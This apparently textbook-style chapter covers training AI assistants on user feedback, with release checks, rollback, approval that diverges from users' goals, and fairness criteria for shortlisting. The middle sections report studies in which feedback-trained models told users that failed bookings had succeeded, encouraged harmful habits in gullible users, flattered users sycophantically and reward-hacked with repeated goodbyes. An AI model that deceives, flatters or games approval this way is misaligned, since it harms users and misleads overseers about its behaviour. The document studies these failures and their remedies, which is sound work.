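Frequent releases produce false alarms. If a developer tests 20 new versions that are exactly as good as the current one, there is a 64% chance that at least one test will show a significant difference. A long-running control group helps check whether the releases have added up to a real improvement. When Netflix redesigned its television screen, Kong and colleagues kept a small group of users on the old artwork models for a month. The new model increased viewing hours by 0.184% compared with that group.

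### Checking general ability

Acceptance rates can improve while the model gets worse at things that recruiters seldom ask for or don't check. The developer therefore needs a fixed set of tests that don't depend on users' decisions. For the assistant, these could include copying salaries correctly, following explicit instructions, refusing improper requests and writing in other languages. Cursor runs its automated tests before each release, which keeps the most obviously damaged versions from reaching users.

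Kleine Buening and colleagues ran such checks after training several models on about 50,000 real user replies from WildChat. These data were off-policy because older GPT models had written the original responses.

| Model and training data | Preference test (AlpacaEval 2.0) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Hard maths and coding requests (ArenaHard-v2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before | 49.3 | 83.9 | 14.0 |
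| Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | 51.9 | 85.0 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | 50.7 | 84.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 37.9 | 81.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | 46.1 | 83.2 | 7.8 |

The smaller model improved most on the preference test but got worse at hard requests. A developer who tested only preferences would have missed that loss. The training method also matters. When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the smaller model to imitate the logged responses, its preference score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because some of the responses came from weaker models.

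Standard tests also miss things that users care about. Cursor found that communication style and how closely an agent's effort matches the task were both important when training its later Composer 2.5, but it says existing benchmarks don't measure either well.

Safety tests need to continue for as long as the model keeps learning. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that a user could gradually steer a personalised model towards unsafe behaviour, and that their method can't distinguish harmful feedback from ordinary feedback. A test at release would not catch changes over the following months.

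### Rolling back and forgetting old decisions

Before releasing a new version, when there is no pressure to defend it, a developer should write the rules for withdrawing it. Suppose the current acceptance rate is 54%. In the first 500 decisions after a release, chance could move the rate by about 4 points in either direction. A rule to withdraw the version if the rate drops by at least 6 points would cause a false alarm less than 1% of the time. The developer should set similar limits for the share of requests that get a draft and for factual errors, because a rising acceptance rate can hide problems with both.

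Returning quickly to an earlier version requires a saved copy of it. Netflix stores each new version of its image data separately, so it can switch a model back to the previous version by changing the settings. For the recruiter's assistant, the developer would need to save copies of her profile or add-on weights as well as the shared model. The developer also has to choose how to handle the decisions collected while the faulty version was running. Rejections of its bad drafts are still useful, but if the software mislabelled them, the next round of training would reproduce the fault.

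Old decisions can become misleading because preferences change. Suppose a recruiter accepted 70% of long drafts over 600 decisions but now accepts 30%. After 100 new decisions, a simple average would still be 64%. If the weight of each decision halves with every 100 that follow it, the estimate would be about 50% after those 100 decisions and 35% after 300. Reducing the weights faster would make the estimate adapt sooner but also make it noisier, because it would depend on fewer decisions.

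Some feedback, such as a correction to a wrong salary, should not expire, because it is as valid after a year as on the first day. A preference for long messages may not last, so the developer can keep factual requirements permanently and gradually give less weight to feedback about taste.

Deleting a decision from the log doesn't remove its effect on a model that has already learned from it. With a text profile, the software can write a new summary from the remaining decisions. With trained weights, the reliable way to remove the effect is to go back to a version from before the decision and retrain it on the remaining decisions. Retraining takes little compute for one recruiter's add-on but a lot for a large shared model.

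The developer also needs to distinguish a change in one recruiter's preferences from a fault in the new version. If the assistant predicts that she will accept 70% of drafts and she accepts only 25 of the last 50, the difference is probably not due to chance. If her colleagues' acceptance rates also fell after the same release, the developer should withdraw that release. If only hers fell, she may have changed her mind or started recruiting for a different kind of post, and the assistant should give her recent decisions more weight.

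## When users approve of outputs that do not serve their goals

Suppose the assistant summarises each candidate for the recruiter, and some summaries leave out a weakness such as a missing qualification. She accepts these slightly more often than complete summaries because they are more pleasant to read. Training on her decisions then pushes the assistant towards leaving out weaknesses. Collecting more of her decisions won't remove this bias, because it is systematic.

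### Why approval and goals part

A user can't check everything. The recruiter sees the summary but not the candidate's whole file, and reading every file would take the time the assistant is meant to save. The problem is worse with agents that search databases or send messages, because she doesn't see most of what they do.

She also decides before she knows the consequences. She approves a shortlist in a minute, but it takes months to find out whether the person she hires is any good. By then the developer may have trained several new versions of the model on her approval.

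Finally, the assistant can change what she approves of. If its summaries praise ambitious candidates for weeks, she may start to look for ambition herself, and her acceptance rate will rise even though the assistant is no better at giving her what she first wanted. This is hard to detect from the log, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

### How training amplifies a small lean

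Suppose 10% of the summaries are incomplete, and the recruiter accepts 66% of those and 60% of the complete ones. With the KL penalty described earlier, the best policy multiplies the odds of an incomplete summary by

$$e^{(0.66 - 0.60)/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 1.82, which raises the share of incomplete summaries from 10% to 17%. If the developer uses the new model as the reference for the next round, the same factor applies again.

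Suppose also that 30% of the candidates she accepts from complete summaries turn out to suit the job, compared with 20% from incomplete ones.

| Rounds of training | Incomplete summaries | Acceptance rate | Suitable candidates accepted per 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60.6% | 17.5 |
| 1 | 17% | 61.0% | 17.2 |
| 5 | 69% | 64.1% | 14.7 |
| 10 | 98% | 65.9% | 13.3 |

After ten rounds, the acceptance rate has risen by five points and the number of suitable candidates has fallen by about a quarter.

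### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far training for user approval can lead a model away from serving users' goals. They used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, over several rounds. Other language models played the users in four settings and supplied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

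- **Booking.** The user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails, which the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate the model down when it mentioned the error. After training, it told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- **Advice on an action.** The user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The trained model left out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
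- **Therapy.** The user wants support for a harmful habit. The trained model encouraged it.
- **Politics.** The user's question reveals an opinion. The trained model agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues also found it in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

A model trained by users who all reward bad advice ends up giving it, which isn't very surprising. The more worrying result came from the therapy setting, when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users from background details and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, those details hinted that the user was gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

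A developer who looked only at averages would probably miss this. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change even when every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. When 2% of users did so in the therapy setting, the differences from the original model disappeared.

These users behaved as prompted, and Williams and colleagues describe the setup for advice on actions as unrealistic. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how training on this kind of feedback affects a model, but they don't show how many people give such feedback. That number matters less than it seems to, because the 2% result shows that a small minority is enough to produce the effect.

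Williams and colleagues trained one shared model, which had to infer what kind of user it was serving. They expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separate set of add-on weights, because those weights would be trained only on that user's ratings. The model could learn to assure a recruiter that her first choice was right, and there would be no text profile that showed this behavior.

### Meta's heart reactions

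*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes milder effects in a live product, Meta's AI chatbot. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues trained a model to earn more of these hearts.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were linked to retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after the first day. After controlling for how heavily people used the chatbot on that first day, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. For someone with a 50% chance of staying, 8% higher odds means a 52% chance. This is a correlation, and people who enjoy chatting with a chatbot may both give hearts and come back regardless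 of what it writes. Retention is also a loose measure of whether users achieved their goals, since someone whose problem is solved may have no reason to return.

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. They used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 requests. Each version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how much that version had changed the rate of hearts in live tests. A developer with a reward model this good can estimate users' approval before releasing anything. But none of the ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show how accurate the reward model would remain once a chatbot starts exploiting its mistakes.

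The main experiment used a 70-billion-parameter model trained with separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts varied.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

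Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount at both weights. The paper's introduction describes gains of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% loss of helpfulness.

The gains in hearts are relative, so a 28% increase takes the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, or 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Although each version answered at least a million prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. The real uncertainty is larger because the interval doesn't account for the likely similarity between reactions from the same user.

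The "bye" column reflects when people give hearts, which is often at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, so training rewarded goodbyes even though they weren't the reason for the hearts. The model began to close with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", and at the higher weight it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user whose messages were unclear. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

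Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight. But goodbyes almost tripled at the lower weight too, and in one of their samples, the model trained at that weight responds to a user's greeting by saying how nice it was to chat.

Some of the extra hearts probably reflect a real improvement. The tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm reply may be what the user wants. But a warmer tone doesn't help a recruiter who wants to know whether a candidate has the right licence.

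### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

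Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the thumbs ratings probably added to the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

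OpenAI's review before release missed the problem. The offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests for release measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage it. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, but that test relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Flattery that raises thumbs ratings in training will also raise them in the test, so a good result gave almost no protection against sycophancy.

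Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the users' approval and went ahead with the release, a decision it later said was wrong.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

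OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It said it would block a release based on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to explain each update's known limitations.

### Approval of conversations that may harm users

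*Who's in Charge?* looks for the same pattern in ordinary use of Claude. It covers three kinds of potential harm. A conversation might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with the model's, or lead her to act against her own values, for example by sending a message the model scripted. A language model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of harm, and its ratings were within one level of human raters' over 95% of the time.

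Of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, about 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and about 1 in 6,000 to distort their actions. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

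The findings on approval come from a different sample of over 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average rated conversation.

We can't conclude from these ratings that distortion causes approval. A user who asks for confirmation that her partner is a narcissist may rate generously in general, or she may like the conversation for its sympathy. Nobody knows how she would have rated a more careful answer, because she never saw one. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and people choose which conversations to rate. But the pattern held within each subject area, so it isn't just that people rate personal conversations more kindly than technical ones.

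A further comparison covered conversations with signs of actual harm. Approval was well below average where users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and come back to say things like "it wasn't me". Part of this drop comes from the method, which counted expressions of regret as a sign of harm. But approval stayed above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People mark down bad outcomes when they notice them, and someone who believes a false claim has no reason to think anything went wrong.

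This matters for the recruiter because she will notice some harms and not others. If a candidate complains about a tactless message, she will regret sending it. But if the assistant's summaries have convinced her that career breaks predict poor performance, she will keep approving shortlists that leave out people with career breaks.

Anthropic stresses in its summary of the research that users usually asked for these verdicts and scripts themselves and accepted them with little resistance. Reducing flattery would therefore solve only part of the problem.

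### Acceptance compared with measured benefit

The most direct way to test whether users approve of outputs that serve their goals is to measure both their approval and their results. The best evidence comes from software development, because researchers can time the work.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for the research organisation METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. They expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

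Programmers who used the code editor Cursor in the trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. Programmers can judge each output well and still lose time overall. Suppose a programmer tries 100 outputs, accepts 44 that each save her five minutes, and rejects 56 after spending five minutes on each. She gains 220 minutes and loses 280, so she loses an hour overall even though she was right to accept all 44. In this case, training for a higher acceptance rate would help her.

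Training on a user's decisions helps less if the outputs she accepts also slow her down. Over half of the programmers said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Accepting such code shows that she expected it to save time, but the trial found that people can expect AI to save them time when it actually slows them down.

This weakens one of the better arguments for acceptance rates, because the Copilot study linked them only to how productive programmers felt. If programmers can believe they are 20% faster while being 19% slower, a measure that matches their beliefs may not match their output.

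The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited programmers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but its data are only weak evidence of how much.

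One way around this is to give everyone the same task. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. The comparison doesn't include people working without AI, but it measures the script's running time, which participants' opinions of the models can't affect.

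An accepted output may also burden people other than the user. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Programmers' coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output rose by less. When programmers used coding agents, their colleagues took longer to review each change, left more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision. A programmer accepts the agent's code before her colleagues review it, so training a model on her decisions would not account for their extra work.

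Evidence outside programming is more limited. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. In one of them, people readily followed the personal advice they got.

Acceptance still has some value as a measure. A recruiter who rejects nearly everything is unlikely to be getting much help, but a rise in her acceptance rate from 60% to 66% is much weaker evidence that she is getting more.

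### Faults that users notice and annotators miss

Developers have a good reason to keep using this feedback despite its biases. Paid annotators follow other people's guidelines, and Han and colleagues argue that the annotators' judgements may not reflect what users care about. An annotator can see that a message to a job candidate is polite and grammatical, but wouldn't know, as the recruiter does, that the salary is last year's or that the candidate turned her down in March.

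OpenAI says the thumbs signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after the April release, when it realised the update was a mistake. User feedback can therefore mislead training and still help developers notice the resulting problems.

Annotators can be manipulated too. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people judging their answers to factual and coding questions. Annotators are partly protected because the model usually has no information about the individual who will judge it and so can't exploit that person's weaknesses, whereas a user's own assistant may have a great deal of information about her.

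Rejections seem safer to learn from than approvals, because a user who complains has usually noticed a specific fault, while one who approves may have missed one. There are exceptions. Han and colleagues' reward model gave low scores to some proper refusals because users seldom give them hearts, and Williams and colleagues' simulated users punished the model for admitting that a booking had failed. The recruiter might also reject an accurate summary because it has bad news about a candidate she likes. A developer can get most of the benefit by treating rejections as reports to investigate. If 30 recruiters reject messages with an outdated salary, the developer can fix the data source and add a test for the error, without rewarding the model for whatever those recruiters accepted.

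### Remedies

#### Other rewards and a low weight

Meta's results support keeping the weight on approval low. Compared with the higher weight, a weight of 0.1 produced about a third of the gain in hearts and a quarter of the loss in helpfulness. But it reduced the side effects without removing them, and developers can't know the right weight in advance. OpenAI's experience suggests that the right weight can also change when developers add other signals, so they have to test all the signals together.

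How the rewards are combined also matters. Han and colleagues applied each reward to its own set of requests, so the helpfulness reward didn't directly score the replies that the model was learning to write for hearts. They suggest giving the heart reward only to replies that also score high on helpfulness. A goodbye could then earn it when the user was leaving, but not when she had just said hello. For the recruiter's assistant, an accept could count only if a separate check showed that the summary included every missing requirement. Such a condition covers only the faults that someone anticipated. Cursor had to change its reward after its coding agent learned to ask needless questions.

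A fixed reference model also limits the damage. In the summary example, the share of incomplete summaries reached 98% because each round used the previous round's model as its reference. If every round used the original model instead, the share would stay at 17% however many rounds the developer ran. However, the same limit would apply to useful changes.

#### Filtering and safety data

Before training, Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to steer users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

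Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the model's benchmark scores. A developer who relied on those benchmarks would have thought the problem was shrinking.

*Who's in Charge?* tested whether an ordinary preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, would do better than raw ratings. For each of 360 prompts written to invite harmful answers, Claude wrote 32 replies and the preference model selected the one it scored highest. This did not reduce the share of harmful replies, nor did it raise it much. Using such a preference model as the reward may therefore avoid adding to the problem, but it won't necessarily correct harmful behaviour the model already has.

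#### Delayed judgements

A developer could ask users to accept or reject an output again once they know its consequences. *Who's in Charge?* recommends research on training that accounts for long-term outcomes. The low ratings from users who regretted acting on Claude's advice suggest that later judgements would catch some harms that immediate ones miss, but they would not catch false beliefs that the user still holds. The developer needs outcomes that don't depend on the user's opinion to catch those, such as whether the candidate replied, passed the interview or stayed for a year.

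Such outcomes are scarce and depend on many things besides the assistant. Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from a model's replies than hearts are. In the earlier example, 30% of candidates accepted from complete summaries suited the job, compared with 20% of those accepted from incomplete ones. Reliably detecting that difference takes about 290 outcomes for each kind of summary, according to the formula for comparing two acceptance rates. One recruiter might need years to produce that many, while a few hundred recruiters could do it in months.

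Measuring outcomes is too slow for training each new version, but it is fast enough for an audit. The developer can check whether the features that training has made more common, such as shorter summaries or warmer language, are associated with better outcomes. If a feature raises acceptance but lowers the share of suitable candidates, the developer has reason to remove it from the reward.

#### Blocking tests for sycophancy

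A blocking test stops a release if the model fails. To test for sycophancy, the developer can ask the same question twice and change only what the user appears to want. For the recruiter's assistant, the developer might request two summaries of each of 200 candidate files, one after the recruiter says she is keen on the candidate and one after she says she has doubts. Both summaries should mention the same missing qualifications. If the "keen" summary omits a problem that the "doubts" summary includes for 30 of the 200 files, the failure rate is 15%. The developer should set the highest acceptable rate before seeing the result.

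The test also has to include the users whom the model treats differently. If 2% of users trigger the bad behaviour and the developer tests with 50 user profiles chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that the test includes none of those users. Williams and colleagues' results suggest testing on requests like those in the training data, adding extra profiles of users who are unusually trusting or eager for agreement, and reporting results for the worst groups separately from the average. If recruiters have their own profiles or add-on weights, the developer needs to test the assistant with those, because the shared model could pass while one recruiter's version fails.

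## Fairness criteria fixed in advance and where they apply

A sycophancy test protects the recruiter, but the assistant's shortlists also affect candidates, who have no say in its training. Developers can protect candidates with fixed fairness criteria that apply regardless of a recruiter's preferences.

### Four criteria for a shortlist

Suppose every applicant for a post is either suitable or unsuitable, and belongs to group A or group B. A group's base rate is the share of its applicants who are suitable. Its false positive rate is the share of its unsuitable applicants whom the assistant shortlists, and its false negative rate is the share of its suitable applicants whom the assistant leaves out. The predictive value is the share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable.

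| Criterion | Condition | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The assistant shortlists the same share of each group | Each applicant's group, and the shortlist |
| Equal error rates | Both groups have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate | The above, and whether each applicant is suitable, including those the assistant left out |
| Equal predictive value | The same share of shortlisted applicants is suitable in both groups | Each shortlisted applicant's group and suitability |
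| Similar treatment of similar individuals | Two applicants' chances of getting on the shortlist differ by no more than the applicants themselves do | A measure of how much any two applicants differ for this post |

The three group criteria follow the definitions that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives for risk scores in criminal justice. The last criterion doesn't need groups. If $M(x)$ is the chance that the assistant shortlists applicant $x$, and $d$ is the measure of difference, it requires

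$$|M(x_i) - M(x_j)| \le d(x_i, x_j)$$

If two engineers are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points. Choosing $d$ is the hard part, because people who disagree about whether a career break should count against an applicant will also disagree about how far apart two applicants are when only one has had a break.

Suitability is hard to observe too. The developer can eventually find out how shortlisted applicants did at interview, but normally nobody interviews the others, so someone has to interview a random sample of them to measure error rates. If the developer instead counted an applicant as suitable whenever the recruiter accepted them, the criteria would measure only how well the assistant matches her judgement in each group, including any bias she has.

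### Why the criteria conflict

Let $p$ be a group's base rate, PPV its predictive value, and FPR and FNR its false positive and false negative rates. Chouldechova points out that these four quantities always satisfy

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ unless the predictive value is perfect. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, with base rates of 50% and 20%, and the assistant has a predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups. It then produces 100 false positives among 500 negatives in the first group and 40 among 800 in the second, so the false positive rates are 20% and 5%.

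| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and shortlisted | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to be shortlisted as one from group B. The developer could equalise the error rates by shortlisting 160 unsuitable applicants from group B instead of 40, but the predictive value for group B would fall to 50%. If the assistant equalises selection rates instead, by shortlisting 350 people from each group, at least 150 of those from group B will be unsuitable, and it will leave out at least 150 suitable people from group A.

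Some pairs of criteria can hold together. The assistant could equalise both selection rates and predictive value by shortlisting 200 people from each group, 160 of them suitable. But it would then leave out 68% of the suitable applicants in group A and 20% of those in group B. A rejected applicant would also be more likely to be suitable in group A (43%) than in group B (5%). In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) consider a stricter version of equal predictive value, in which every score has to imply the same chance of being suitable in both groups. They prove that when base rates differ, no two of this stricter criterion, equal selection rates and equal error rates can hold together unless the score is perfect or carries no information.

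The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts use. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating had the same predictive value for both groups. Chouldechova showed that, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended, a score with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* explains that the result is mathematical and applies to human decisions as well, so replacing the software with a judge wouldn't help.

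### Small tolerances

Few developers would insist on exact equality, and a small tolerance can be enough to remove the conflict. Suppose the base rates are 50% in group A and 40% in group B. With a predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, the false positive rates are 20% and 13%. If group B's predictive value drops to 78%, its false positive rate rises to 15%, and the groups differ by no more than 5 percentage points on any of the three measures. With base rates of 50% and 20%, a 5-point tolerance isn't enough. Even if group B's predictive value drops to 75% and its false negative rate drops to 15%, its false positive rate only reaches 7%, which is still 13 points below group A's.

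Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, looked for compromises of this kind in five real datasets, on subjects such as exam results, loans and diabetes. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a personal characteristic, such as sex or race, they searched for a set of people to select that kept the two error rates and the predictive value close across groups. They found such a set for 29 of the 32. In their analysis, a 5% margin was enough when base rates differed by up to 10 percentage points, and in some cases by up to 20.

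The base rates themselves matter, as well as the gap between them. For one US outcome, the search succeeded with a gap of 21 points between racial groups, whose base rates were between 49% and 69%. It failed for a Ukrainian exam with a gap of only 6 points, where the base rates were 4% and 11%. It may also fail in recruitment, because often only a few applicants for a post are suitable.

A bigger limitation is that the search used the true outcomes, which an assistant doesn't have when it draws up a shortlist. Bell and colleagues therefore showed that acceptable selections usually exist, but not how to build a model that finds them.

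Tolerances also have a price that the developer can work out in advance. Smola and Smola prove that in each group, the share of suitable applicants selected can exceed the share of unsuitable applicants selected by at most

$$\frac{\text{gap in selection rates} + \text{larger gap in error rates}}{\text{gap in base rates}}$$

If the developer allows 5 points for each of the two gaps in the numerator and the base rates differ by 30 points, the limit is 10/30, or about 33 points. An assistant that shortlists 80% of suitable applicants then has to shortlist at least 47% of unsuitable ones, which makes it a poor filter. If the base rates differ by only 10 points, the limit is 100 points, which no assistant can exceed.

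Another way round the conflict is to apply different criteria at different stages. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes earlier work that makes scores equally meaningful in both groups and equalises error rates only in the final decisions. However, this requires whoever uses the scores to apply a cut-off mechanically, which a recruiter who reads the profiles herself won't do.

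### General-purpose language models

Many of the assistant's outputs, such as messages, job adverts and answers to general questions, don't involve selecting anyone. In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025) consider each of the usual fairness criteria and argue that a general-purpose language model can't meet any of them across everything it does.

*Unawareness* means keeping sensitive characteristics, such as gender, out of the model's input. A developer can do this with a table of applicants by deleting a column. It is harder with text, which is full of clues. Language models can guess a person's age, location and gender from their Reddit posts. Removing the clues can also spoil the text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Alice, who had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. Removing Portugal from the sentence would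 also remove the reason her trip was easy.

*Group criteria*, such as equal error rates, need a defined population. A court can check a risk score on the defendants in its own district, but a chatbot has users in many populations, and a model that meets a criterion in one may not meet it in another.

*Similar treatment of similar individuals* requires a measure of similarity, and it is hard to see what single measure would suit job applications, medical questions and short stories.

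*Counterfactual fairness* requires that the model would have given a person the same output if, say, their gender had been different. Testing this takes more than swapping the name on a CV, because the person's education and career might have been different too. The developer would need a causal model of those differences for every use.

To create *fair representations*, a developer removes all information about a sensitive characteristic from a model's internal encodings of the data. But a model that should ignore a person's sex when assessing a loan may need that information to give medical advice.

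*Producer-side fairness* comes from research on search and recommendation, where it usually means giving the people who supply content a fair share of visitors. If a chatbot directly answers a question about roasting coffee beans, there may be no visitors to divide among the websites it learned from.

Finally, systems that are fair on their own may be unfair when combined. Suppose two filters each pass half of group A and half of group B. If they pass the same half of group A but opposite halves of group B, half of group A gets through both filters and nobody from group B does.

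This is a convincing case against certifying a general-purpose model as fair. It is weaker as a claim of impossibility, because several of the obstacles come from the number of populations, uses and characteristics to check. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically. They also say that conflicting group criteria can't all be met in real settings "even to an approximation", which is hard to reconcile with Bell and colleagues' results. They recommend testing models separately in each context, and most of these objections are much weaker in a narrow context such as shortlisting.

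### Who should appear when the model invents people

Suppose the recruiter asks the assistant to invent a chief executive for a sample job advert. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had six language models each invent a US chief executive 30 times. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Whether that is too many depends on the comparison. Women are 33.0% of US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents, and an equal split between genders would make 50% of the characters women.

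The usual criteria can't determine which figure is right. Equal selection rates compare how a system treats existing people, but an invented executive isn't chosen from a pool of applicants. Error rates and predictive value depend on a true outcome, and whether an invented executive is suitable has no true answer. Similar treatment requires real individuals to compare, and counterfactual fairness requires a causal model of a person who doesn't exist. Unawareness is satisfied automatically because the request never mentioned gender, but that doesn't limit how uneven the characters' gender split can be.

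Zheng and colleagues conclude that anyone who scores such outputs must first defend a target, which means stating what the outputs are for, whose representation counts, how much weight each person gets, and which data measure the result. For requests about public life in general, they choose the resident population and weight every resident equally. They would use the workforce figure only if the purpose were to reproduce the workforce, because that figure partly reflects past barriers to getting the job.

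They then tested how much the choice of target matters, using 51,840 generated characters from 12 places and six roles. The main results covered race or ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. With the resident population as the target, the models' characters scored 0.51 to 0.61 on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. Switching the target to equal shares for every category raised or lowered the score for a given place and role by 0.28 to 0.36 on average. The same outputs can therefore be judged differently depending on the target.

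These scores come from prompts that told the models to state each characteristic, so they don't show how models describe people unprompted. Zheng and colleagues also don't call the gaps unfair, since someone could defend a different target. They studied only text, but the same question applies to open-ended requests for pictures.

### Monitoring what a model generates

*Conditional Fairness for Generative AIs* (Cheng, Ruess and colleagues, 2024) shows that a developer can define and enforce a fairness criterion for the invented people in generated images. The criteria apply to a sequence of images, not to single images. A weak version requires every group to appear eventually, and a stronger one requires each group to reappear within a set number of relevant images, such as 50. The criteria are conditional on the subject, so a developer can set one limit for pictures of business leaders and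 another for pictures of poor people.

The software enforces the limit as follows.

1. It checks whether the request concerns the chosen subject and leaves the characteristic open. If the user has asked for a woman, it doesn't interfere.
2. It keeps a countdown for each group, which starts again whenever that group appears.
3. When the countdowns are about to run out, it adds an instruction to the user's request so that a missing group appears in time.

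Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with four ethnic groups and a limit of 50 images. If the first 47 images of business leaders all show Asian people, the software specifies a different one of the other three groups for each of the next three images.

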